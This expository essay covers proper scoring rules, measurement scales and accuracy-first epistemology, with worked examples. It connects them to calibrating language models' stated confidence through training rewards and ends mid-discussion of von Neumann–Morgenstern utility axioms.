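# Measuring epistemic error on a numerical scale, and scoring rules as training rewards for language models' stated confidence

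## Stated confidence, error and scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number. For a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, the best-known rule, the Brier score, returns 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Scoring rules began in meteorology around 1950 as a way to grade forecasts. Philosophers later used the same formulas to measure how far a person's beliefs are from the truth. More recently, machine-learning researchers have used them in the rewards that train language models, so that a model loses reward when it gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

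Both later uses depend more on the size of the number than grading does. A philosopher who adds up scores over many beliefs treats a score of 0.49 as an amount of something. An engineer who adds a score to a reward for correct answers has to decide how much weight the score gets relative to a correct answer.

Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the everyday example "I'm 70% sure I switched off the gas". An inaccuracy measure is a function that assigns a loss to a credence, or a set of credences, given what is true. The Brier score and several rivals can serve as inaccuracy measures.

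The nearest counterpart in a language model is its stated confidence, which many papers call "verbalized confidence". This is the probability of being correct that the model writes out with its answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes it from two other signals: the probabilities that the model computes for the words it produces, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. The signals can disagree. For example, a model's word probabilities may be reliable while its stated numbers are not, or the reverse. People who use a model, and software that acts on its output, see only the text. But the stated number depends on both how uncertain the model is internally and how accurately it puts that uncertainty into words, and no score computed from the number alone can separate the two.

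### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Miscalibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates how the same predictions could yield very different ECEs if the evaluator used more bins or put equal numbers of answers in each.

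A model can be well calibrated without being more confident in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones. The ability to separate the two by confidence is called discrimination, and it is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with ties counting as half a win, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

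Three invented models show how much the measures can differ. Each answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Steady gives a confidence of 0.7 on every question. Sorter gives 0.9 on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right, and gives 0.5 on the other 50 and gets 25 right. Halver gives the same answers as Sorter but halves every confidence, to 0.45 and 0.25.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Average Brier score |
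|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Sorter | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Halver | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

Steady is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy brings ECE to zero while giving right and wrong answers the same score. Halver is poorly calibrated but ranks answers as well as Sorter does, and AUROC measures only ranking. Anyone who took Halver's 0.45 at face value would throw away answers that are right nine times in ten.

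Both faults raise the Brier score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes how an average score equals the difficulty of the questions, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination. The difficulty term here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three models. Steady has no penalty and no credit. Sorter has a credit of 0.04. Halver has the same credit and a penalty of about 0.13.

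Real systems show something like the contrast between Steady and Sorter. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with an internal signal and with a signal based on behavioural consensus. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, which are statistically indistinguishable, yet the consensus signal received more than twice the discrimination credit of stated confidence. Each signal's ECE comes from a somewhat different set of questions, so the match is rough, but ECE alone would have given a reader no reason to prefer any of the three.

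### Four scores for one proposition

In the table, x is the probability that someone states for a proposition, and "ln" is the natural logarithm. The table gives four ways to turn x into a loss, with three worked values for each. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) sets out all four.

| Score | Loss if true | Loss if false | x = 0.7, true | x = 0.7, false | x = 0.99, false |
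|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − x)² | x² | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Log | −ln x | −ln(1 − x) | 0.36 | 1.20 | 4.61 |
| Spherical | 1 − x/√(x² + (1 − x)²) | 1 − (1 − x)/√(x² + (1 − x)²) | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Absolute value | 1 − x | x | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The spherical loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between two arrows drawn from the origin. One arrow ends at (x, 1 − x), and the other represents the truth, ending at (1, 0) for true or (0, 1) for false. Under the log score, stating probability 1 for a falsehood gives an infinite loss, while the other three scores never exceed 1.

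The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the squared score in 1950, looking for a rule that forecasters could not game by being dishonest. I. J. Good introduced the log score in 1952. In 1956 John McCarthy first clearly stated the property Brier wanted, now called strict propriety. A scoring rule is strictly proper if its expected loss is lowest only when the stated probability equals the probability used to take the expectation. Sign conventions differ. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards that a forecaster wants to maximise, while Waghmare and Ziegel treat them as losses. Most training papers need rewards, which they get by negating the loss.

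A little calculus shows which rules qualify. Suppose the probability that the proposition is true is p, and a forecaster is deciding what x to state. The expected Brier loss is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x².

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to x is −2p(1 − x) + 2(1 − p)x, which simplifies to 2(x − p). It is negative when x is below p and positive when x is above p, so stating p, and only p, minimizes the expected loss.

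For the log score the expected loss is −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x), with derivative

−p/x + (1 − p)/(1 − x) = (x − p)/(x(1 − x)).

The denominator is positive for any x between 0 and 1, so the sign again depends only on whether x is above or below p, and the expected score is again best when x equals p. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) proves this the same way. The spherical score is also strictly proper.

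The absolute-value score rewards exaggerated confidence. Its expected loss is p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x = p + (1 − 2p)x, which is a straight line in x, so the best report is 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below it. At p = 0.7, an honest forecaster expects a loss of 0.42, one who exaggerates to 0.9 expects 0.34, and one who claims certainty expects 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery find the same fault in the linear score, a counterpart for forecasts of continuous quantities, and call it improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

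Levinstein gives an example in which the absolute-value score rates absurd credences as more accurate whatever happens, not just in expectation. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone will draw one at random. One person has credence 1/3 in each colour. Another has credence 0 in each, which is absurd because one of the balls must be drawn. Whichever ball it is, the first person is off by 2/3 for that colour and by 1/3 for each of the others, for a total of 4/3. The second person is off by 1 for the drawn colour and by 0 for the others, for a total of 1. Under the Brier score, the first person's total is 2/3 and the second's is 1, so the first person counts as more accurate.

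Strict propriety guarantees different things depending on what p means in these formulas. If p is the forecaster's own credence, strict propriety guarantees only that an honest report has the best expected score according to that credence, however foolish it is. p can also be the real frequency with which a certain kind of answer turns out correct, which is how *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses it for language models. The algebra is the same, but the rule then favours reports that match that frequency. This second reading applies when actual outcomes decide a model's reward.

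### What kind of scale the scores form

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation can be measured. After years of debate, its 19 members still disagreed. Their test case was a scale of loudness by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. One member held that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it means to add sensations. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that measurement takes several forms. He classified scales by the changes that can be made to their numbers without losing information.

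On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Geologists rank minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but any other rising series of numbers would work as well. On a cardinal scale, which Stevens called an interval scale, ratios of differences also have meaning, and only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the step from 20 to 40 degrees is twice the step from 10 to 20, and the same is true in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 36 and 18 degrees. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that 60°C is not twice as hot as 30°C, because the zero is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 140 and 86. On a ratio scale, the zero is fixed and only the unit is arbitrary, so ratios of the numbers themselves have meaning. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank, whether they are measured in metres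 or inches.

Stevens argued that averages make sense on an interval scale but, strictly speaking, not on an ordinal scale, where equal gaps between numbers may not represent equal amounts. Strict propriety is defined in terms of expected loss, which is an average, so the definition already treats the score as cardinal.

The absolute-value and Brier scores show how much depends on this. For a single proposition, the Brier score is the absolute-value score squared. Squaring preserves the order of positive numbers, so the two rules always agree on which credence is closer to the truth, and they are the same ordinal scale. Yet the Brier score rewards honest reports, whereas the absolute-value score rewards pretended certainty. Stevens had offered squaring as a test. If a scale still serves its purpose after its values are squared, it is not even an interval scale. A rule meant to elicit honest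 probabilities stops serving that purpose when its values are squared.

Requiring strict propriety rules out some bad scales, but infinitely many strictly proper rules remain, and they can disagree about which forecaster did better. Suppose two propositions are both true. Forecaster A gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.99, and forecaster B gives 0.3 to each.

| Rule | Total loss for A | Total loss for B | More accurate |
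|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.9604 + 0.0001 = 0.9605 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 | A |
| Log | 3.912 + 0.010 = 3.92 | 1.204 + 1.204 = 2.41 | B |

For a true proposition, both rules rank a credence of 0.99 above 0.3 and 0.3 above 0.02, but they give different sizes for the gaps. Forecaster A does worse than B on one proposition and better on the other, so which forecaster does better overall depends on which difference is larger. An ordinal scale cannot settle this, because it gives only the order. By the Brier score, A loses 0.470 on the first proposition and gains 0.490 on the second. By the log score, A loses 2.708 and gains only 1.194, because that score heavily penalizes a credence near zero in a true proposition.

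Multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, changes its units but not its propriety or its rankings. No such change can turn the Brier score into the log score, because the Brier penalty has a maximum and the log penalty can grow without limit. If inaccuracy is a cardinal quantity, then at most one of these scores measures it.

More data would not remove the disagreement either. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that a forecaster who states the true probabilities scores best in the long run under every proper rule, but that different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) constructs a case with bell-shaped forecasts and concludes that strict propriety alone does not determine which of two imperfect systems is better. It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Researchers have often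 found that the choice of rule makes little difference, but Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, attribute that to the small set of popular rules in such comparisons. When they applied a wider family of rules to forecasts of world events, they found that conclusions varied greatly. Even the popular rules differ between forecasting sites. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the log score, so A could rank above B on one site and below B on the other.

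The same distinction applies to the measures used for language models. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so an ordinal scale is enough for it, while ECE and the Brier score require the numbers to be probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because models' stated numbers are often off-scale even where their order is informative.

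### Rewards for correct answers

Language models that reason step by step get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to produce outputs that receive higher rewards. In mathematics and question answering, the standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because a program checks each answer against a known solution.

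Wang and colleagues describe the usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. An update then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits on the size of each step. Repeated over thousands of questions, this raises the share of correct answers.

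Suppose now that each response ends with a stated confidence. A correct answer earns 1 whether the stated confidence is 0.95 or 0.30, and a wrong answer earns 0 at any confidence. Because the stated confidence doesn't change the reward for a given answer, training doesn't systematically favor one number over another. The numbers can still drift, because the same parameters produce the answer and the confidence. Damani and colleagues cite studies in which models that began well calibrated became overconfident after reinforcement learning.

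The reward also favours guessing. Admitting ignorance earns 0, the same as a mistake, so even a guess with one chance in a hundred of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, drawing on work by Kalai and colleagues, note that most benchmarks score answers the same way.

An obvious fix is to ask the model for its confidence during training and use a scoring rule to make the reward depend on it. One question this raises is whether the scores measure a real quantity, the inaccuracy of a belief, or only reflect someone's choice of scale. Levinstein doubts that any intuitive notion of accuracy could make one measure correct for everyone, while other philosophers have tried to derive the right measure from first principles.

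The other question is what happens when we use these rules to train language models to state their confidence, especially when the training reward adds a scoring rule to the reward for correct answers. This sum determines how many correct answers it takes to offset a confident error. With equal weights and the log score, the penalty for one wrong answer stated at 0.99 confidence exceeds the reward for four correct ones. With the Brier score, the penalty is slightly less than the reward for one correct answer.

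## Deriving a measure of accuracy from axioms

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it rained last night and a credence of 0.6 that it did not. Their total Brier score is (1 − 0.6)² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rained. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have scored 0.50 either way. Lower Brier scores are more accurate, so this person could have been certain of being more accurate without learning whether it rained.

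One set of credences dominates another if it has a lower loss in every possible world, where a world is a complete specification of which propositions are true. Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability: certain truths get 1, nothing gets less than 0, and when two propositions can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. Credences of 0.6 that it rained and 0.6 that it didn't are incoherent, because they add up to 1.2, while the credence that it either rained or didn't must be 1. Probabilism is the view that rational credences must be coherent.

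The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that every incoherent set of credences, like the one in the example, has a coherent set that dominates it under the Brier score. A graph shows why for two propositions. The horizontal axis is the credence in rain, and the vertical axis is the credence in no rain. The point (1, 0) represents the world where it rains, and (0, 1) represents the world where it doesn't. The coherent pairs form the line between these two points, and the Brier total in each world is the squared distance to that world's point. Moving from any point off the line to the nearest point on it reduces both distances, so it lowers the Brier total in both worlds. For the credences (0.6, 0.6), the nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5).

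De Finetti imagined a miser who receives a dollar for stating numbers and then pays part of it back under a quadratic penalty. He didn't have to justify the formula, because a miser dislikes losing money however the loss is calculated. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, wanted an argument for probabilism that didn't depend on money. But a thinker who cares only about accuracy has no reason to avoid a penalty unless it measures inaccuracy, so the new argument needs a premise about which formulas measure inaccuracy.

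*Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains* (Nielsen, 2022) explains that every argument of this kind combines two premises with a theorem. The first premise is about which measures are admissible, and the second is that it is irrational to hold dominated credences. Philosophers disagree mainly about the first.

### Closeness and compromise

Joyce proposed six conditions on a measure of inaccuracy, four of which describe closeness to the truth. The first requires that the loss never be negative, vary continuously with the credences, and grow without limit if a credence does. The second requires that the loss depend only on the credences and the truth-values. The third requires that moving one credence closer to the truth, with the rest fixed, always lower the loss. The fourth requires that equal distances from the truth give equal losses in every world.

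The condition about moving one credence closer to the truth is enough to rule out calibration as a measure of accuracy. Take four propositions, of which the first two are true. Credences of 1/2 in all four are perfectly calibrated, because half of the propositions are true. Credences of 1, 1, 1/10 and 0 are all closer to the truth but have a small calibration error. Joyce adds a case in which someone has credences of 9/10, 9/10, 1/2 and 1/2, with strong evidence for the first two propositions, and then learns that exactly two of the four are true. They should lower the last two credences towards 0, but to guarantee perfect calibration they would have to ignore the evidence and lower the first two to 1/2.

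The assumption that accuracy depends only on credences and truth-values is more contentious. Suppose Copernicus was as confident that the earth's orbit is a circle as Kepler was that it is an ellipse. Neither is exactly right, so both beliefs get the same loss, yet Kepler's was surely closer to the truth. Joyce replies that Kepler's belief supported many other true beliefs, such as that the earth's average distance from the sun varies with the season, so Kepler's beliefs as a whole were more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case from Graham Oddie. The flag of Suriname has one star. One person splits their credence equally between two stars and three, and another is certain that there are two. Oddie thinks the second person is closer to the truth, because two is closer to one than three is. But the Brier score gives the first person a loss of 1.5 and the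 second a loss of 2, and nearly every other measure in this literature also rates the first person as more accurate. If Oddie is right, these measures leave out part of what it is to be close to the truth.

The remaining two conditions apply to any two sets of credences that are equally inaccurate in some world. Symmetry requires that moving the same fraction of the way from either set towards the other has the same effect on accuracy. Convexity requires the set halfway between them to be more accurate than both. Joyce defends convexity on the grounds that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue", by which he means that if changing your credences doesn't make you more accurate, making the same change again shouldn't either.

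According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, Patrick Maher objected in 2002 that this rationale supports only a weaker condition. The table shows how the two conditions differ for three pairs of credences, assuming it rained.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Brier loss | Absolute-value loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.6 |
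| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.6 |

Each row adds 0.2 to both credences in the row above. Under the absolute-value score, neither step improves accuracy, which fits the rationale. But the score violates the convexity condition, because the halfway pair is no more accurate than the other two. Maher also proved that weakening the condition to let the halfway set be equally inaccurate would not be enough, because some measures would then meet every condition without supporting the dominance theorem. In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), Joyce conceded that the original conditions were not all well justified.

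### Choosing a distance

Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism I*, tried to narrow the acceptable measures of inaccuracy to one. They assume that inaccuracy is an increasing function f of distance from the truth, with f(0) = 0. For a single credence, the distance is the absolute difference between the credence and the truth-value. For a set of credences, it is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

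There are now two ways to find the loss of a whole set. One is to apply f to the overall distance, and the other is to add up the losses of the single credences. If f left distances unchanged, credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would get √0.5, or about 0.71, by the first method and 1 by the second. Leitgeb and Pettigrew compare this conflict to a court that may convict only if two facts hold. One judge accepts both facts, and each of the others accepts a different one. A majority accepts each fact, yet a majority would acquit. They see no principled way to rank the two methods, so they require them to agree. For any differences a and b, this means

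f(√(a² + b²)) = f(a) + f(b).

If g(t) = f(√t), the requirement becomes g(a² + b²) = g(a²) + g(b²). The only increasing functions that satisfy it are g(t) = λt, for some positive constant λ. So f(a) = λa², which is the Brier score multiplied by a constant. Leitgeb and Pettigrew give two more arguments for the same result. In the one they find most convincing, they take the slope of expected loss to measure how urgently, and in which direction, someone should revise a credence, and they require the slope for a single credence to match the slope for the whole set.

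This result is stronger than is necessary for a cardinal scale. Only the unit λ is free, so the measure is on a ratio scale in Stevens's classification, although its zero comes from the convention that perfect credences have no loss.

But this derivation of the Brier score depends on Euclidean distance. Leitgeb and Pettigrew say that they do not argue for their geometrical framework, and that other measures might be legitimate in another framework. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replaces Euclidean distance with city-block distance, which adds up the absolute differences. The same demand for consistency then becomes f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), so f(a) = λa. This is the absolute-value score, which rewards false certainty.

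The sequel, *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (Leitgeb and Pettigrew, 2010), derives probabilism and the standard rule for learning from evidence. It also finds that the approach conflicts with Jeffrey conditionalization, a well-known rule for revising credences when the evidence is uncertain. Leitgeb and Pettigrew count this against Jeffrey conditionalization, but someone who trusts that rule could count it against their measure of accuracy instead.

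D'Agostino and Sinigaglia (2010) also derive the Brier score, up to the choice of zero and unit, without assuming Euclidean distance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they assume that the total loss is a sum, where each term is an increasing function of the difference between a credence and the truth-value. They use the same function to measure how far apart any two sets of credences are, and add a condition about order.

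In an example of the order condition, Ann's credences in four propositions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob's are 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. They rank the propositions in the same order. Ann's first two credences differ by 0.2, as do her last two, and both of Bob's gaps are 0.1. Because the gaps match, the condition requires that swapping Bob's first two credences leave him as far from Ann as swapping his last two would. Measured by the sum of squared differences, his distance from Ann is 0.10 after either swap. The sum of absolute differences violates the condition, because it gives 0.6 after the first swap and 0.4 after the second.

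The main objection is that nothing in the idea of accuracy requires a measure based on differences instead of ratios. With ratios throughout, the conditions admit a log score that counts only the credences in true propositions. Someone who was certain of everything, including contradictions, would then have a loss of zero in every world. (The log score in the earlier table avoids this because it also penalizes credence in falsehoods.)

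### The case against the absolute-value score

The dominance argument cannot succeed unless something rules out the absolute-value score. In the urn example, credences of 0 in all three colours have a loss of 1 under this score, while credences of 1/3 have a loss of 4/3. More generally, if someone gives all three colours the same credence x, the loss is (1 − x) + 2x = 1 + x whichever ball is drawn, which is smallest when x = 0. Incoherent credences therefore dominate coherent ones under this score, so the dominance argument would count against probabilism.

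Maher and Paul Horwich have defended this score as the right measure of accuracy, and it is arguably the simplest reading of "distance from the truth". Rejecting it because it favours incoherent credences would beg the question, since the argument is meant to show that rational credences are coherent.

Joyce's 2009 paper comes close to doing this. It replaces the convexity condition with the requirement that no set of credences ever dominates a coherent one. This excludes the absolute-value score at once. The defence of the requirement goes through objective chance:

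1. Any coherent set of credences could match the objective chances.
2. Someone who learned that it did, and learned nothing else, ought to adopt exactly those credences.
3. If another set dominated them, it would be just as reasonable to adopt that set, so the first set would not be the only rational choice.
4. So no set can dominate them.

Alan Hájek denied the first step, because people have credences about mathematics, ethics and the chances themselves, and it is doubtful that such claims have chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a parallel argument would also protect incoherent credences. A mischievous god, for example, could convince someone that a certain incoherent set of credences is the only rational response to their evidence. The natural reply, that no incoherent set could be the only rational response, assumes probabilism.

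Joyce also discusses an argument that needs only particular cases. For example, a credence of 1/6 that a fair die will land on six is clearly reasonable. For scores that raise the difference between credence and truth-value to some power, the table shows which credence has the lowest expected loss, as calculated by someone whose credence is 1/6.

| Power | Credence with the lowest expected loss |
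|---|---|
| 1 (absolute value) | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.04 |
| 2 (Brier) | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.31 |

Under every score considered except the Brier score, someone with a clearly reasonable credence would expect some other credence to score better. This argument excludes the absolute-value score without assuming that every rational credence is coherent, so I would not call it circular, but it relies on a prior judgement about which credences are rational.

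Frank Ramsey suggested another starting point in 1926. Suppose a tray holds m toadstools, k of them wholesome, and someone must give each toadstool the same probability of being wholesome. Ramsey held that the best probability is k/m. In *Consequences of Calibration* (2026), Williams and Pettigrew turn this into a test for measures of accuracy. A measure passes if, when every proposition gets the same credence, the loss is always lowest when that credence equals the proportion of propositions that are true. They prove that the additive and continuous measures that pass are exactly those that strictly proper scoring rules generate. Many measures therefore pass, including the Brier score.

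A line of algebra shows how close the test is to strict propriety. If everyone of the m propositions gets credence x, the total loss is k times the loss for a truth plus (m − k) times the loss for a falsehood. Dividing by m gives

(k/m) × (loss of x if true) + (1 − k/m) × (loss of x if false).

This is the expected loss of x when the probability is k/m. So the test amounts to strict propriety for every fraction, and continuity helps extend it to the numbers in between.

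In the urn example, the proportion of truths is 1/3. The Brier total, (1 − x)² + 2x², is lowest at 1/3, while the absolute-value total is lowest at 0. The test therefore excludes the absolute-value score without relying on coherence or chance. But a defender of that score can ask why the proportion should be best. The three truth-values are 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1/3 and a median of 0. The mean minimizes the total squared difference, and the median minimizes the total absolute difference. Accepting Ramsey's claim therefore means preferring the mean. That preference is natural for anyone who wants credences to match frequencies, but it is a further assumption, beyond the idea that credences should be close to the truth.

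### Adding up the losses

Most of these derivations assume additivity, meaning that the loss of a set of credences is the sum of the losses of its members. Pettigrew once defended this assumption on the ground that a person's credences are a loose collection and not a unified state. In *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, Pettigrew (2022) finds that defence flimsy, because accuracy might also depend on how credences relate to one another. For example, perfect credences are equal for any two truths, so perhaps equal credences in two truths deserve some credit. The Brier score, though additive, gives this credit: credences of 0.6 and 0.8 in two truths have a total loss of 0.20, while 0.7 and 0.7 have a total loss of 0.18. But Pettigrew identifies only one other relational feature that additive measures capture, which is coherence.

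Levinstein has raised a different problem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An additive measure can give more weight to the topics someone cares about, but how much a topic matters may depend on what is true. A stranger's well-being may matter much more to you in worlds where you meet and fall in love. If the weights vary between worlds, the measure is no longer strictly proper and the dominance argument fails.

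Pettigrew responds to the doubts about additivity by dropping it and arguing for probabilism from continuity and strict propriety alone. Nielsen, who corrected errors in the formal results in a separate paper, weakens both conditions further. Nielsen also extends the argument to people with credences in infinitely many propositions, whom the earlier theorems did not cover, but this extension requires a condition that limits how large some losses can be.

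Conditions strong enough to support probabilism can leave almost everything about how to measure inaccuracy open. One of Nielsen's examples is a measure that assigns, in every world, a loss of 0 to every coherent set and a loss of 1 to every incoherent set. This measure meets all of Nielsen's conditions, and coherent sets trivially dominate incoherent ones, but the loss doesn't depend on what is true. Nielsen presents it as a trivial case and also gives a less trivial one.

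### How much of the scale dominance uses

Once the total losses are given, the dominance argument uses only their order within each world, so an ordinal scale for each world is enough. The coherent pair dominates because its total is lower both if it rained and if it stayed dry, at 0.50 against 0.52 in each case. Any strictly increasing function of the totals preserves this order, and the function can differ between worlds. For instance, the coherent pair still dominates if we square the totals for rain, which gives 0.25 and 0.27, and multiply the totals for dry weather by 1,000, which gives 500 and 520.

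A rescaling that preserves every case of dominance can still destroy strict propriety. For example, taking the square root of the Brier total gives the Euclidean distance between the credences and the truth values. For coherent credences in rain and no rain, this distance is a constant times the absolute-value score, which is not strictly proper.

Taking the square root of each proposition's loss before adding changes the result. This gives the absolute-value score, under which 0.6 and 0.6 total 1 in both worlds, as do 0.5 and 0.5, so neither pair dominates. As with forecasters A and B, the sizes of the losses matter when they are added, and the objection that accuracy is not a quantity applies to that step. Expected losses, which strict propriety and the die argument rely on, also require comparisons between worlds.

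The zero point also matters when people have opinions about different numbers of propositions. Someone with credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain has a total Brier loss of 0.50. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain and no opinion about the other proposition has a total of 0.25, so dropping an opinion counts as an improvement. Averaging the losses avoids this result, but then a person whose only opinion is certainty in a trivial truth gets a perfect score. Jennifer Carr, who began the study of such cases, compared them to the problem in population ethics of ranking populations of different sizes.

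### Different measures, different replacements

If many measures are legitimate, they may favour different replacements for the same incoherent credences. Aaron Bronfman raised this objection in unpublished work. The first row of the table shows an incoherent pair of credences, and the other rows show three possible replacements.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Brier, rain | Brier, dry | Log, rain | Log, dry |
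|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.23 | 0.70 | 5.30 |
| 0.68 and 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 2.28 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.21 | 4.61 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 0.58 | 2.77 |

Under the Brier score, 0.68 and 0.32 dominate the original pair, but under the log score they do worse if it rained. The pair 0.90 and 0.10 dominates under the log score but does worse under the Brier score if it stayed dry. In this example, 0.75 and 0.25 dominate under both rules, but the dominance theorem doesn't guarantee a shared replacement across a wide family of measures. Without one, every replacement that is sure to improve accuracy under one measure could reduce it under another, and it may be reasonable to keep the original pair.

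One response is to argue for a single measure, but that requires defending something like Euclidean distance. Another draws on Joyce's suggestion that accuracy may be too vague for exact numbers, in which case we should look for what holds under every reasonable way of making it precise. Under each such measure, some coherent set of credences dominates the incoherent set. The incoherent credences are then defective under every measure, even if no single replacement is better under all of them. This second response seems fair if the aim is only to show that something is wrong with the credences, but it leaves their holder without guidance about what to believe instead.

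Even using the Brier score alone can lead to odd corrections. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson describe someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and who has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Under the Brier score, every pair that dominates these credences changes the 0.7, which is the only credence that the evidence supports. The coherent pairs that dominate them have a credence in heads between about 0.53 and 0.57. The obvious correction, 0.7 and 0.3, does not dominate the original pair, because its loss is higher if the coin lands tails (0.98, compared with 0.65).

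## Whether comparisons of accuracy support a numerical scale

The derivations from axioms all start with a function that assigns a number to each set of credences, and they differ over the function's shape. In *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019) ask what justifies assigning these numbers. They wrote the paper in 2014 and archived a longer version in 2019 after, by their account, failing to satisfy journal referees.

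Leitgeb and Pettigrew argue that credences and truth-values lie on the same scale because both are numbers. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that anyone can rescale the wavelengths of visible light and the frequencies of audible sound to run from 0 to 1, but it doesn't follow that red is closer to middle C than to blue.

They argue against anyone who holds both that epistemic value is a numerical quantity and that it has nothing to do with what people prefer. They call the second view epistemic puritanism, and claim that puritans have given up the only good reasons for believing that epistemic value is numerical.

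### From comparisons to numbers

A representation theorem gives conditions, called axioms, under which non-numerical comparisons have the same structure as a set of numbers. Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, illustrates this with length. We can tell which of two rods is longer by laying them side by side, and we can join rods end to end. Numbers represent length if the longer rod always gets the larger number and two joined rods get the sum of their numbers. Some axioms must hold if any such numbers exist, while others, which Elliott calls structural, only help the proof or narrow its result.

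A uniqueness result shows how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers. An ordering of finitely many things gives only an ordinal scale. A cardinal scale requires something more, such as a way to combine things, as when we join rods end to end to measure length.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries, which award prizes with known probabilities, to supply the extra information needed to put preferences on a numerical scale. If someone prefers an orange to an apple and an apple to nothing, we can give nothing a utility of 0 and the orange a utility of 1. The apple's utility is then the probability at which a chance of an orange, with nothing otherwise, is exactly as good to that person as an apple for sure. If that probability is 0.6, the step in utility from nothing to an apple is one and a half times the step from an apple to an orange.

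The method works only if preferences satisfy four axioms, along with some technical conditions.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Totality | Of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent | Every option has a place on the scale |
| Transitivity | Someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z | Preferences never run in a circle, which numbers cannot do |
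| Continuity | If y ranks between x and z, some lottery over x and z is worse than y and another is better | A break-even probability exists, so no prize is infinitely good or bad |
| Independence | Someone who prefers y to x also prefers a chance of y to the same chance of x, with the rest of the lottery unchanged | A prize contributes the same amount whatever the other prizes are |

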